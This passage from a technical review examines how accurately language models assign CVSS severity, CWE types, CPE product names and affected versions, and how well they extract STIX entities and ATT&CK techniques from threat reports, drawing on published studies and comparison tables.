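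**The models counted serious damage as a change of scope.** In an example from the CVSS specification, a flaw in Microsoft Word lets an attacker compromise all the system files on a computer. The correct scope is "unchanged" because Word and those files are under the same authority, but all eight models answered "changed". A current frontier model answered correctly, though it may have memorized the example from the published specification.

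When a report leaves out information, models tend to assume the worst case, for example that anyone on the internet can call a vulnerable function. This helps explain why they so rarely recognise low-severity flaws. One plausible route to serious damage is enough to justify a high score, so an assessor can give a low score only after ruling out every worse route, and reports seldom contain enough information for that.

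The third habit is only partly a mistake. The CVSS user guide tells assessors to assume a reasonable worst case for library code, because a library's authors can't know how other programs will use it. Human analysts do something similar. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Talos* (2026) includes a flaw that Talos, Cisco's security research group, had rated as a local attack, and that the NVD's analyst changed to "network" because too little information was available. A model trained on such labels will learn to make the same assumption. Analysts sometimes make the opposite change, however. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for VulnCheck* (2026) includes a flaw that the NVD changed from "network" to "local" because the vulnerable program reads the malicious file locally.

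Four reports are also too few to show how common each cause is. The researchers didn't count the causes in the other 236 reports, so their explanation is plausible but not well tested.

They did check whether a current model makes the first mistake. One of the four reports they gave Claude Opus 5.5 described a website that lets people change an account's email address without entering the password. The model reasoned that an attacker could change the address, request a password reset and take over the account. It rated the impact on confidentiality and integrity "high" and scored the flaw 6.1. The person who reported the flaw had not claimed that an account takeover was possible.

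The researchers then had another copy of a model rewrite the report under fixed headings that separated the effects the reporter had observed from the consequences they claimed. Opus still mentioned a possible takeover but lowered both ratings to "low", for a score of 4.2. An earlier rewrite, which stated that the reporter did not claim a takeover, had produced a score of 2.4. The wording of the rewrite can therefore change the score by nearly two points for the same flaw.

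It isn't obvious which score is right. The NVD gave this flaw 3.5, while the supplier and researcher had agreed on 8.1 on Huntr, apparently because they counted the takeover. A score of 6.1 is an overestimate against the NVD's label but an underestimate against Huntr's. Many security engineers would want to know about the takeover, but it is probably safer to report it separately and leave it out of the score unless somebody has shown that it works.

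### Asking for ratings or for a score

A model can give a severity score directly, or it can choose the eight ratings and let ordinary software calculate the score. Evidence is mixed on whether the second method is more accurate.

For the fine-tuned Stanford model, the choice made no difference. It had learned to write the ratings before the score, and the score it wrote nearly always matched them. The word-count classifiers give a cleaner comparison, because the researchers trained separate versions for each approach:

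| Method | Severity band correct, direct | Severity band correct, from ratings | Average score error, direct | Average score error, from ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 67.1% | 67.1% | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Random forest | 66.9% | 64.0% | 0.98 | 1.03 |

Logistic regression had the same overall accuracy either way, but it made different errors. When it predicted the ratings, it found 73% of the critical flaws, up from 51%, but only 45% of the flaws it rated critical were actually critical, down from 52%. A team most afraid of missing a critical flaw would accept that trade, but a team already overwhelmed might not.

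The effect was much larger for Phi-3.5-mini before fine-tuning. In a sample of 2,000 records, the NVD rated 13.3% critical. The model labelled 62.4% critical when it wrote the severity in words, but the ratings it chose for the same records implied that only 3.4% were critical. Using its ratings raised the share of correct severity bands from 20.8% to 43.5%, but also raised the average score error from 1.58 points to 2.08.

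Feng and colleagues compared a plain request for a score with a prompt that told the model to assess each rating first. The second prompt changed the results for GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and the larger Llama model by between −2.5 and +2.1 percentage points, within the margin of error. Three of the four small models improved by 10 to 12 points, and the other got 7 points worse.

Separate ratings are still the better choice for most teams, mainly because they show a reviewer the assumptions behind the score, which a 9.8 alone does not. For example, if the vector lists no privileges required, the reviewer can check whether the attack needs a login.

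The prompt can also let the model mark a rating as undetermined. When the researchers allowed this, both Claude models they tested marked the attack vector and the privileges required as undetermined on all three reports about library code. Somebody still has to choose a value, but the team can then apply the same policy every time.

### What is known about 2026 models

In Jafarikhah's test, GPT-5 beat GPT-4o on all eight ratings. Feng's team argues that stronger models won't necessarily do better, since DeepSeek-R1 was no more accurate than GPT-4o, but both models are nearly two years old or older, so the comparison is weak evidence about current ones. The team plans to test frontier models systematically when it has the funding.

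The largest body of evidence on newer models comes from Anthropic, which uses its Claude models to find flaws in open-source software. Unlike a model filling in a CVE record, Claude has the source code and can often run an attack before it rates the flaw, so its accuracy isn't directly comparable with the figures above.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) reported on 198 findings that outside experts had reviewed. The experts gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases and were within one band of it in 98%.

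A later check by Echo, a company that sells software supply chain security, was much less favourable. Echo examined 27 published flaws for what Ynetnews' *AI finds vulnerabilities faster* calls its Mythos Readiness Report. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* reports that the model's rating differed from independent CVSS scores and the maintainers' assessments in 14 of the 27 cases. It was too high in 13 and too low in one. Of eight flaws the model rated critical, only one kept that rating.

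So one check found 89% agreement and the other 48%. Both Anthropic and Echo have a commercial interest in the answer, but neither figure has to be wrong. Anthropic's newer data help to explain the difference. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard that compares Claude's ratings with those of outside security firms, and by 2 November it covered 1,868 findings:

| Claude's rating | Firms: critical | Firms: high | Firms: medium | Firms: low | Same rating |
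|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 | 56% |
| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 | 96% |
| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 | 91% |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 | 79% |

Overall agreement was 88.0%, close to the April figure. Always answering "high" would have agreed with the firms 65% of the time, and the kappa from the table is 0.78, so Claude did much better than chance. However, the firms were re-assessing flaws that Claude had already rated, and they may have leaned towards its ratings if they saw them first.

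The firms upheld only 170 of Claude's 302 critical ratings, a lower rate than for all ratings combined. Critical ratings made up 30% of Echo's sample, compared with 16% on the dashboard, which would lower agreement even if the model were equally accurate. But this explains only a small part of the gap, because at the dashboard's rates about 22 of Echo's 27 ratings should still have matched, and only 13 did.

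A more important difference is whose ratings the models' ratings were compared with. Anthropic used security firms' ratings, while Echo used CVSS scores and ratings from the software's maintainers. Claude rated a flaw in MinIO, a data-storage program, as critical, one band above the outside firm's rating of high and two above the maintainers' rating of medium. Anthropic points out that maintainers often have their own severity rules that Claude can't see.

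Maintainers sometimes have a specific reason for a lower score, though they may also want their software to look safer than it is. Claude rated a flaw in Temporal Server, which runs long sequences of tasks for other programs, as critical because an attacker could control other users' tasks. The maintainers scored it 2.3, explaining that an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential and could affect only tasks the attacker knew about.

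The agreement rate also depends on which findings are compared. Anthropic's dashboard includes only findings that the company has reported to maintainers or plans to report, and the company gives priority to severe ones. A flaw that a firm downgrades to medium or low is therefore less likely to appear in the table. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's May update, covers a broader group of 1,752 reviewed findings that the model had rated high or critical. Of these, 1,587 were real flaws, and reviewers confirmed 1,094 of those (69%) as high or critical. The equivalent share in the November table is 96%. Newer models may explain some of the increase, but selection probably explains much of it. The true rate of agreement across everything Claude finds is therefore probably below 88%.

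Other developers have found inflated severity ratings in their own tools. OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview*, an announcement of a product that looks for flaws in code, reports that the company cut the rate of findings with exaggerated severity by more than 90% during testing. A relative reduction doesn't show how many such findings remain, but it suggests that developers can reduce the problem without waiting for suppliers to write better reports.

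In Anthropic's table, the inflation is mostly in the critical ratings. Claude rated severity too high in 169 of its 225 disagreements with the firms, and 132 of those 169 were critical ratings. Among the findings it rated below critical, it was too low 56 times and too high 37 times. A team with little time for review could recheck only the critical ratings, which make up 16% of the findings and 59% of the disagreements, but it would miss the 19 flaws that the firms considered critical and Claude did not.

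## Weakness types, product names and affected versions

A weakness type or product name has to match one entry in a long official list, whereas each severity rating has only a few possible values. A model can describe a flaw correctly and still choose the wrong entry.

### How the CWE list is organised

The CWE list has broad entries, called classes, and more specific ones below them, called bases and variants. CWE-119 covers any access to memory outside a buffer, which is a block of memory set aside for some data. The entries below it include CWE-787, for writing outside the buffer, and CWE-125, for reading outside it. CWE-122 is narrower still and covers only overflows on the heap, the memory that a program requests while it runs.

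MITRE tells analysts to choose the most specific CWE entry that fits the root cause. It discourages or prohibits using some very broad entries as labels, which leaves 842 to choose from. Nong and colleagues found that over 16% of the CWE assignments in their NVD audit used discouraged or prohibited entries. CWE-20 and CWE-400, two of the three types that Apache gave Log4Shell, are both discouraged.

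The root cause is often hard to find in a CVE description, because descriptions tend to focus on what an attacker can do. One flaw in the audit involved an encryption method that needs a new number, called a nonce, for every message. The software picked its nonces at random, so they could repeat, and a repeat could let an attacker recover a secret key. The NVD labelled the flaw by its consequence, CWE-200 (exposure of sensitive information), instead of its cause, CWE-323 (reuse of a nonce). A model that reads only the description can easily make the same mistake.

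### Common and rare types

The fine-tuned model that Dixit and colleagues tested chose the NVD's weakness type for 70.9% of the 2024 records. Nearly all of its correct answers were for the 100 types that were most common in its training data. The figures for common types in this table follow from the other two rows:

| Weakness type | Records | Fine-tuned language model | Word-count classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
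| Among the 100 most common | 33,302 | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Any other | 3,023 | 7.0% | 0% |
| All | 36,325 | 70.9% | 67.2% |

The word-count classifier could output only the 100 common types. The language model could output any CWE number, but this added only about 210 correct answers. At least 48 of the 512 types in the test data never appeared in the training data. Both methods were almost perfect on cross-site scripting and SQL injection, which are common types that descriptions usually mention by name.

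Some of the errors are arguable. For an authentication bypass in GoAnywhere, a file-transfer program, the NVD assigned CWE-425 (direct request) and the model predicted CWE-287 (improper authentication), which is at least as natural a reading. For a flaw in an NVIDIA driver, the NVD's label was out-of-bounds read, but the description mentioned only unauthorised access to files and a limited disclosure of information, so no model could have worked out the label from that text. NVD analysts also read the advisory, which puts a model given only the description at a disadvantage.

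Models can still struggle to identify the weakness type when they read the code. At the CVE Program's (2026) July forum on AI and vulnerability discovery, Obinna Okeke of Bowling Green State University reported that models are better at detecting vulnerable code than at classifying it. They may find the right general family but choose the wrong entry. Okeke concluded that models can help narrow down the candidates but that nobody should treat them as authoritative classifiers.

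The programme's notes on the talk give no accuracy figures. The comparison is a little unfair to classification, because random guessing gets about half of yes-or-no questions right but almost never picks the right type out of 842. High detection rates can also be misleading. In *OmniVul*, Kandalam, Duong and colleagues tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 363 of 400 vulnerable samples, but also 121 of 122 safe ones.

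The same test supports Okeke's point about families and entries. On a scale from 1 to 5, the models' explanations of the root cause scored between 4.0 and 4.7, but the weakness types they assigned scored only 2.7 to 3.3. Part of this gap may come from the scoring method, since another model marked the answers claim by claim, so a partly correct explanation could still earn points.

### Narrowing the list before choosing

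A model can write a CWE number from memory or choose one from a list of candidates. The simplest way to provide a list is to put it in the prompt. *JevVibe* (2026), a system for generating secure code, does this with a fixed list of 50 types and instructs the model not to choose a broad parent when a more specific child clearly applies. A fixed list prevents invented numbers, but it also limits accuracy. Even a list of the 100 most common types would have left out the right answer for 8.3% of the records in the Stanford test.

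The tool that Nong's team used for the NVD audit searches all 842 permitted types in stages. Claude 4.6 Opus profiled each type in advance under eight headings, such as root cause, trigger conditions and differences from similar types, then grouped the types separately under each heading. For each new vulnerability, the cheaper GPT-5.4-mini writes a profile under the same headings and picks the best-fitting group and a runner-up for each one. A type stays on the shortlist only if it belongs to one of the two chosen groups under all eight headings. The model then scores each remaining type separately. If its confidence in the top-scoring type is low, it looks for more evidence and tries again, up to three rounds in total.

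The researchers compared this tool with single prompts and with TreeVul, an older classifier that reads code changes, on 100 vulnerabilities:

| Method | Exact match | Exact or defensible | Model cost per record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged tool, mainly GPT-5.4-mini | 85% | 92% | $0.07 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus, one prompt | 74% | 83% | $0.17 |
| TreeVul | 52% | 65% | – |
| GPT-5.4-mini, one prompt | 46% | 59% | $0.03 |

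The staged method nearly doubled the small model's accuracy, from 46% to 85%, but it is unclear how much of the gain came from narrowing the list. The staged method could also search for further evidence and read about five times as much text, while the single prompts received only the initial sources. It also relied on profiles written by the larger model. Its lead over Opus is fairly uncertain too, because the test had only 100 cases.

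All four methods would probably do worse on ordinary records, because the researchers excluded ambiguous cases. They kept a vulnerability only if two of them agreed that the NVD's label was clearly right.

Filtering under eight headings is also risky, because one bad choice of groups removes the right type for that round. For the tool to reach 85% overall, its filters must have kept the right type at least 98% of the time on average. If each filter had kept it 95% of the time, the tool could not have exceeded 66%.

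### Credit for near misses

Whether the parent of the correct weakness type deserves partial credit depends on how the user plans to use the label. Someone counting all memory errors can use CWE-119, but someone collecting examples of out-of-bounds writes will miss every record that has only this parent label.

A child of the right type is riskier because it adds a claim. If an advisory mentions only a buffer overflow and a model outputs CWE-122, the label adds that the overflow is on the heap. That may be right, but a reader can't confirm it from the advisory. Siblings deserve less credit than a parent or child, even though they are close together in the hierarchy, because they can be different flaws with different consequences, such as an out-of-bounds read and an out-of-bounds write.

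It therefore makes more sense to credit answers for being supported by the evidence than for being close to the right type in the hierarchy. Nong and colleagues did this by hand for the "exact or defensible" column above. They counted an answer if the evidence supported it under a reasonable interpretation, and being a neighbour of the right type wasn't enough. For records that the NVD had labelled CWE-416 (use after free), the tool chose that exact label in only 22% of cases, but its answer was exact or defensible in 93%.

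Partial credit for near misses doesn't make up for a weak classifier's errors. Only 13 of the 54 misses that GPT-5.4-mini made with a single prompt earned it, compared with 7 of the staged tool's 15 and 9 of Opus's 26. People's mistakes are usually far off too. In about 80% of the 434 wrong labels that the researchers confirmed in the NVD, the correct type belonged to a different family.

The main weakness of this approach is that someone has to decide which labels are defensible. The researchers accepted some labels that describe a consequence instead of a cause, but counted CWE-200 for the nonce flaw as an error. A study should report the exact figure alongside the lenient one so that readers can see how much these decisions affect the result.

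### How a record identifies a product

*Unveiling Hidden Links Between Unseen Security Entities* (2024) gives the CPE name for version 37 of Fedora, a Linux-based operating system:

`cpe:2.3:o:fedoraproject:fedora:37:*:*:*:*:*:*:*`

In a CPE name, the version follows the vendor and the product, and the last seven fields cover details such as the edition and language. Fedora's vendor is listed as "fedoraproject", although a model might reasonably write "fedora" or "redhat", after the project's sponsor. The CPE dictionary is also inconsistent. *Software Vulnerability Analysis Using CPE and CVE* (2017) found one version of Adobe's AIR software under the product name "adobe_air" and another under "air".

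Most flaws affect many versions, so a record usually gives a range with a start, an end or both. Each boundary either includes or excludes the version it names.

Suppose that a company called Larkfield Systems sells a program called PaperQueue. A flaw first appeared in version 4.0.0, and the company fixed it in 4.2.7. The dictionary lists the vendor as "larkfield_systems". This table shows which installations a scanner would flag if a model got one detail wrong:

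| Record | 3.9.0 (safe) | 4.1.3 (vulnerable) | 4.2.6 (vulnerable) | 4.2.7 (fixed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: from 4.0.0, before 4.2.7 | – | Flagged | Flagged | – |
| Vendor written as "larkfield" | – | **Missed** | **Missed** | – |
| Range ends "through 4.2.7" | – | Flagged | Flagged | **False alarm** |
| Range ends "before 4.2.6" | – | Flagged | **Missed** | – |
| Range starts at 4.2.0 | – | **Missed** | Flagged | – |
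| Range has no start | **False alarm** | Flagged | Flagged | – |

A record that names the wrong vendor hides the flaw from every customer of the affected product. Listing versions "through 4.2.7" as affected when 4.2.7 contains the fix raises a false alarm for everyone who has already installed it, and they will notice the error only after wasting time on it.

Some records also need to list a combination of products. *VulCPE* (2025) describes "running on/with" configurations, which pair a vulnerable product with one that is not vulnerable, such as the operating system it runs on. If a model lists both as vulnerable, a scanner will flag every computer with that operating system.

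The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General reports that CPE statements take up most of the NVD's enrichment time and are especially slow to write when a product isn't in the dictionary yet. Suppliers can't edit the dictionary, so they email changes to NIST, where an analyst processes each one by hand. NIST is developing a console that would let suppliers submit entries directly.

Product data can therefore arrive weeks after the record itself. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) tracked a group of CVEs linked to Anthropic's Project Glasswing. On 10 September, 71% of those published since the programme expanded in June had a CPE configuration in the NVD. By 28 October, the figure was 93%.

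Package URLs avoid part of this work. They identify a package by the public registry that distributes it, as in this one for a version of Log4j:

`pkg:maven/org.apache.logging.log4j/log4j-core@2.14.1`

The package URL lists the registry, Maven, followed by the publisher's group, the package name and the version. Anyone who knows where a package comes from can write its URL without waiting for NIST, and a program can check the name against the registry. At the July forum, Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat recommended package URLs for connecting flaws in open-source components to the products that contain them. They are less useful for the Siemens device in the Log4Shell record, because no public package registry distributes its firmware.

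### Generating or retrieving a product name

There is much less evidence on how accurately models name products than on severity or weakness types. *VulLibGen* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023), an early system, had a language model write the name of the affected package directly. The researchers fine-tuned the model, gave it retrieved information and added a search step to correct the names it produced. They also submitted 60 pairs of vulnerabilities and packages to GitHub's advisory database.

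There is a strong case for retrieving candidate CPE names before a model chooses one, because many of the correct strings are arbitrary. For example, a model can extract "Larkfield PaperQueue" from an advisory, and ordinary software can then search the CPE dictionary for similar entries. The model chooses one of them or answers that none fits. *SMSI* (2026), which automates threat modelling for industrial systems, similarly uses fixed lookups for structured data such as CPE names and language models for interpreting prose.

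The search has to be loose enough to find the right entry and strict enough to leave out unrelated products. The 2017 method accepted names within two single-character edits of the search term. This catches misspellings but misses "adobe_air" for "air", so the method also used extra search terms. Unrelated products can also have names within two edits of each other, such as "git", a tool for tracking changes to code, and "gimp", an image editor. The method also required the vendor to match, which prevents many such mistakes.

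Retrieval also changes the kind of error that remains. A dictionary lookup will catch a product that a model may invent when writing freely, but it won't catch a wrong choice from a list, because every product on the list is real. A "none of these" option is therefore important, especially for new software that isn't in the dictionary. *SMSI* reports that CPE matching can also fail when a system's description is vague, and in that case a longer list of candidates won't help.

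### Working out which versions are affected

In a test by Kandalam and colleagues, five models gave some of their weakest answers on version numbers. Asked which Linux versions contained the fix for a vulnerability, they scored between 1.6 and 1.8 out of 5, even with web search results in the prompt. The researchers examined 12 vulnerabilities more closely and found invented details in the answers for four, and the models often gave inaccurate version information. Linux is a difficult case because its developers maintain several versions at once and one fix can appear in many releases.

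If an advisory gives the range of affected versions, a model only has to copy it. But often the advisory gives only the fixed version, and somebody has to find out when the flaw first appeared. *Vulnerability-Affected Versions Identification* (2025) describes automated approaches that either search each version for the vulnerable code or trace the change that introduced it. In *Exploring Early Vulnerability Analysis via Automatic Identification of Vulnerability-Introducing Commits*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested tools of the second kind on tcpdump, which records network traffic, and Vim, a text editor. They had traced the origins of 226 flaws in the two projects by hand.

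SZZ, an algorithm from 2005, looks up who last changed the lines that a fix deleted. It fails when a fix only adds a missing check. The researchers' own tool, D-SZZ, identifies the data that the fix checks or corrects and traces the code that uses it. Neither involves a language model. LLM4SZZ and Vercation both ask a language model to help find the vulnerable code:

| Tool | Language model | Vulnerable versions missed: tcpdump / Vim | Safe versions among those listed: tcpdump / Vim | F1: tcpdump / Vim |
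|---|---|---|---|---|
| SZZ | None | 30% / 19% | 2% / 2% | 82% / 89% |
| LLM4SZZ | GPT-4o-mini | 41% / 25% | 1% / 2% | 74% / 85% |
| Vercation | GPT-5-mini | 18% / 15% | 4% / 13% | 89% / 86% |
| D-SZZ | None | 5% / 8% | 6% / 3% | 94% / 95% |

On Vim, the 2005 algorithm had a higher F1 than either tool that used a language model. LLM4SZZ rarely listed a safe version as vulnerable, but it missed a quarter of the vulnerable versions on Vim and two fifths on tcpdump, which is the more dangerous kind of error for a scanner. It missed them because it tended to identify a change too close to the fix as the source of the vulnerability.

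Both language models are small and no longer current, and Qi and colleagues were testing their own tool against its competitors, so a frontier model might well close the gap. But Vercation used considerable computation, about 430,000 tokens for each fix, while D-SZZ took an average of 14 seconds on one server. Language models did better on a separate set of Linux fixes, where the developers' notes on each fix already named the change that had introduced the flaw. The best model had an F1 of 66% for finding the exact change, compared with 44% for D-SZZ.

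Models also make mistakes when they only have to check whether a version falls within a given range. *PentestEval* (2025) reports that models judged version 5.0.20 of ThinkPHP, a web framework, to be outside a range written as 5.0.0 ≤ ThinkPHP5 ≤ 5.0.23. They got it right when the prompt expressed the same range in words. Weaker models such as GPT-4o-mini failed often. Ordinary software can make this comparison reliably if it treats each part of the version as a number. If it compares versions as text, it will put 4.2.10 before 4.2.7.

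The NVD's ranges are a poor standard for testing any of these methods. Qi's team compared them with start dates traced by hand in a larger set of recent vulnerabilities, and 85% of the NVD's ranges began too early, in one case by nearly 27 years. This is probably because analysts often know only the fixed version and mark everything before it as vulnerable, a cautious choice that produces false alarms on old versions instead of missed flaws. The team reported 16 of the errors, and the NVD confirmed and corrected all of them. Until the NVD corrects the rest, a model tested against its ranges will score worse for finding the right starting version than for leaving it out.

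## Threat reports: missed details and wrong links

A threat report can run to thousands of words about several groups, programs and victims, while a CVE record covers one flaw. Whoever converts the report to STIX has to decide which facts to include and how they connect.

### From a passage to a record

This short passage is invented:

> In May, Copper Heron emailed fake invoices to shipping firms in Norway. Opening the attachment installed MossGate, which added itself to the programs that Windows starts at login. It then contacted 203.0.113.20 for instructions.

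Turning it into a STIX record takes five steps:

1. Find the entities: Copper Heron, the shipping firms, Norway, MossGate, the address and two behaviours (emailing an attachment and starting at login).
2. Give each one a type. Copper Heron is a threat actor, the firms are an identity, Norway is a location, MossGate is malware, and the behaviours are attack patterns.
3. Decide which pairs are related. MossGate and the address are, but Norway and the address are not.
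4. Name each relationship, using the STIX list. MossGate "communicates with" the address.
5. Map the behaviours to MITRE ATT&CK, a public list of techniques that attackers use. The emailed attachment is T1566.001 (Spearphishing Attachment), and starting at login is T1547 (Boot or Logon Autostart Execution).

The last step involves a long list. Das, Banik and colleagues (2026) count 222 techniques and 475 more specific sub-techniques in the version they used for *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities*.

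An analyst might record seven links between the seven objects. If a model misses MossGate in the first step, it loses four of them:

| Link | If the model misses MossGate |
|---|---|
| Copper Heron targets the shipping firms | Kept |
| The shipping firms are located in Norway | Kept |
| Copper Heron uses an emailed attachment | Kept |
| The emailed attachment delivers MossGate | Lost |
| Copper Heron uses MossGate | Lost |
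| MossGate uses automatic start at login | Lost |
| MossGate communicates with 203.0.113.20 | Lost |

The model's recall is 86% for objects but only 43% for links. A recipient can still block the address, but the record doesn't link it to Copper Heron.

A wrong type can also remove a link. In STIX, malware is software written to do harm, while a tool is legitimate software that an attacker misuses. If the model labels MossGate a tool, the object stays in the record, but the standard doesn't define "communicates with" for tools. A program that offers only the relationships the standard defines will leave out the link to the address.

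### AZERG, step by step

Lekssays, Sencar and Yu (2025), in *From Text to Actionable Intelligence*, measured the first four steps separately. They built a tool called AZERG by fine-tuning a small Mistral model. For their dataset, security experts labelled 4,011 entities and 2,075 relationships by hand in 141 reports. They tested on 11 reports from eight security companies whose reports were not in the training data.

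| Step | GPT-4o, F1 | AZERG, precision | AZERG, recall | AZERG, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the entities | 62.8% | 90.9% | 78.8% | 84.4% |
| Assign types | 64.8% | 88.5% | 88.5% | 88.5% |
| Find related pairs | 93.2% | 92.2% | 98.9% | 95.5% |
| Name the relationship | 79.5% | 84.6% | 84.6% | 84.6% |

(Assigning a type and naming a relationship each require one answer per item, so precision and recall are equal.)

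In the first step, AZERG missed 291 entities and added 108 wrong ones. GPT-4o missed about half of the entities. AZERG missed over a quarter of the references to organisations and platforms, often because the text didn't make clear whether they were involved in the attack. Lekssays and colleagues also blame indirect references, the many aliases of attacker groups, and passages full of file hashes and addresses.

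Few of the wrong additions in the examples are made up. One passage describes how a malicious program called DodgeBox encrypts its settings. DodgeBox is the only thing in the passage that STIX records, but GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and AZERG all listed the encryption method as well.

For related pairs, the balance reverses. AZERG missed only 6 and wrongly connected 47. The task design probably explains much of this. A model has to identify each entity unprompted, but the software asks it about every pair that STIX permits. The model therefore can't skip a pair, but it has many chances to answer "related" wrongly.

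The scores for the later steps must assume correct input, because a model that had missed a fifth of the entities could not find 98.9% of the pairs. A link is correct only if the model finds both entities, gives both the right type, connects them and names the relationship correctly. If mistakes were independent, AZERG would get only about 41% of links completely right without human help (0.788² × 0.885² × 0.989 × 0.846). The real figure may well be higher, because the entities with the most links are often the most prominent in the text. AZERG also lets a person correct the output after each step, which keeps errors from carrying over into the next one.

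A single misreading can cause many errors. One report described V3G4, a variant of the Mirai malware, and the 13 vulnerabilities it exploited. AZERG correctly linked the vulnerabilities to V3G4, but wrongly linked them to Mirai too. In another report, AZERG linked the group Shuckworm to Russia, Ukraine and the Russian security service, but didn't repeat those links for the group's two aliases. The researchers count this as six missing links. That is a little harsh, because STIX can store aliases inside a single object, which would make the extra links unnecessary.

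AZERG's scores provide little evidence about the fifth step. Its data include only attack patterns that a report mentions explicitly, so it did not have to recognise a technique from a description of what the attacker did.

### Copying indicators and inferring techniques

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *CyberThreat-Eval*, tested that harder task with material from Microsoft's threat-intelligence team. The benchmark covers the three stages of the team's work: choosing which articles deserve attention, searching for more information, and drafting a report. For drafting, it has 1,310 indicators (explicit traces of an attack, such as addresses and file hashes) and 1,565 technique labels.

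| Model | Indicators, precision | Techniques, precision | Techniques, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.4% | 27.9% | 22.7% |
| o3-mini | 85.0% | 34.8% | 17.6% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 88.5% | 23.9% | 18.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 69.4% | 17.7% | 14.1% |

The models missed at least 77% of the techniques, and most of the techniques they listed were wrong. The main results don't include recall for indicators, so they don't show how many indicators the models missed.

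Indicators are easier to extract because they have a recognisable form and a model only has to copy them. But the form can be misleading, and one model reported a commit ID, which identifies a change to some code, as the hash of a malicious file. Both can be strings of 40 hexadecimal characters, so only the surrounding text distinguishes them.

Models often have to infer a technique from a description of what the malware does. *CTI2TTP* (Cheng, Li et al., 2026) gives the example of malware that writes itself to the Windows "Run" registry key to survive a restart. This is T1547, like MossGate's behaviour, but the description shares almost no words with the technique's official name. A model may choose a technique whose name sounds closer to the description, or skip the sentence because it doesn't seem to describe a technique.

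GPT-4o did much better in the researchers' own test of 150 full reports. When asked to reason step by step and list the techniques in one pass, it had a precision of 70% and a recall of 51%, so it still missed about half of the techniques. The researchers accepted the broad technique without the sub-technique and used different reports and labels, so it isn't clear how much each factor contributed to the gap.

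In CTI2TTP, a model first lists every separate action in the report, and ordinary software finds the sentences that describe each one. The model then proposes several techniques for each action and checks each proposal against those sentences and the technique's official definition. With GPT-4o, this raised recall to 96% and precision to 82%. Removing the initial list of actions lowered recall by 19 percentage points, while removing the final check lowered precision by 27 points and recall by 16.

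The gain was largest for rare techniques. For those that appeared in fewer than five reports, recall rose from 35% to 83%. Other models benefited less. F1 rose from 65% to 71% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but fell from 68% to 62% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which accepted too many weak proposals. The method's success may depend partly on how GPT-4o behaves.

When a model misses a technique, advice on how to stop the attack can also be lost. Haque, Hamer and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single Reports*, compared the protective measures that follow from a model's list of techniques with those from the correct list. They used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, on reports about three well-known attacks. One fine-tuned version missed 15 techniques in the reports on XZ Utils, a compression program into which an attacker had inserted a back door, and therefore missed 23 of the 32 recommended measures. For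 Log4j, it missed 6 techniques and 8 of the 38 measures.

Combining reports on the same attack can recover some missing details, because one report may describe what another leaves out. Median recall for the eight language-model methods was 57% with combined reports and 44% with single reports in earlier data. The two sets of reports covered different attacks, so combining reports may not explain the whole difference.

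### Full-length reports

The best-known warning about this work comes from Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*. They pointed out that earlier studies with impressive results had used sentences or short paragraphs of about 18 to 106 words. Their own test used 350 real reports with an average length of 3,009 words. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2, all from 2024. Without examples in the prompt, the three models had these ranges:

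| Item to extract | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker group | 87–89% | 87–89% |
| Campaign (group and start date) | 72–77% | 72–77% |
| CVE identifiers | 67–72% | 87–90% |
| How the attackers got in | 53–68% | 74–83% |

The models missed 10% to 13% of the CVE identifiers, and about 30% of the identifiers they listed were not in the reference record. Omissions can't be separated from wrong answers for the group or campaign, because each report has one correct answer and naming the wrong group counts as both a wrong item and a missed one. Mezzi and colleagues take a campaign recall of 72% to mean that the models overlooked 28% of campaigns, but the models may have found those campaigns and got the dates wrong.

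Fine-tuning often reduced performance. GPT-4o's recall for attacker groups fell from 87% to 68%. But Gemini got better at identifying how the attackers got in, and its F1 score on that task rose from 71% to 87%.

The evidence of inconsistency is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The researchers ran each extraction ten times with the same input, and their intervals for precision and recall were at most two percentage points wide. But the intervals are for average scores, which can stay the same while the answers for individual reports change, so the results don't show how often a second run would give an analyst a different CVE identifier.

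To test calibration, the researchers compared the probabilities that GPT-4o assigned to its answers with how often those answers were right. The average gap was 28 percentage points for answers about CVE identifiers and 13 points for answers about how the attackers got in. Adding examples to the prompt increased the gap for CVE identifiers to 35 points.

Mezzi and colleagues argue that long reports cause errors because they cover much more than the attack in question. A report on one group may mention others that used the same method, or earlier attacks by the same group. This is plausible, but they give only one example that shows the effect of length on the same report. For the rest of their case, they compare their scores with those of other papers.

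In *From Unreliable to Usable*, Qian (2026) tested newer models on the same collection in October and found strong support for this explanation. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash found 96% to 98% of the groups in the test reports and 86% to 88% of the CVE identifiers, but only 6% to 7% of the identifiers they listed were in the reference record. GLM listed an average of 15 identifiers per report, while the reference never had more than two. GPT-6.1-Sol, a much stronger model, found 90% of the identifiers, but only 6% of those it listed were in the reference.

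These figures don't mean that models have become ten times less precise since 2024. Qian counted every mention that a model extracted, while the reference lists only the main entities of each attack. Mezzi's team used a narrower rule. A breakdown of 360 extracted items, weighted to represent the full output, is more informative:

| Extracted item | Share |
|---|---|
| Mentioned in the report only as background | 65.6% |
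| Relevant to the attack but missing from the reference | 19.9% |
| Correct | 10.0% |
| No support found in the text | 1.2% |
| Other | 3.3% |

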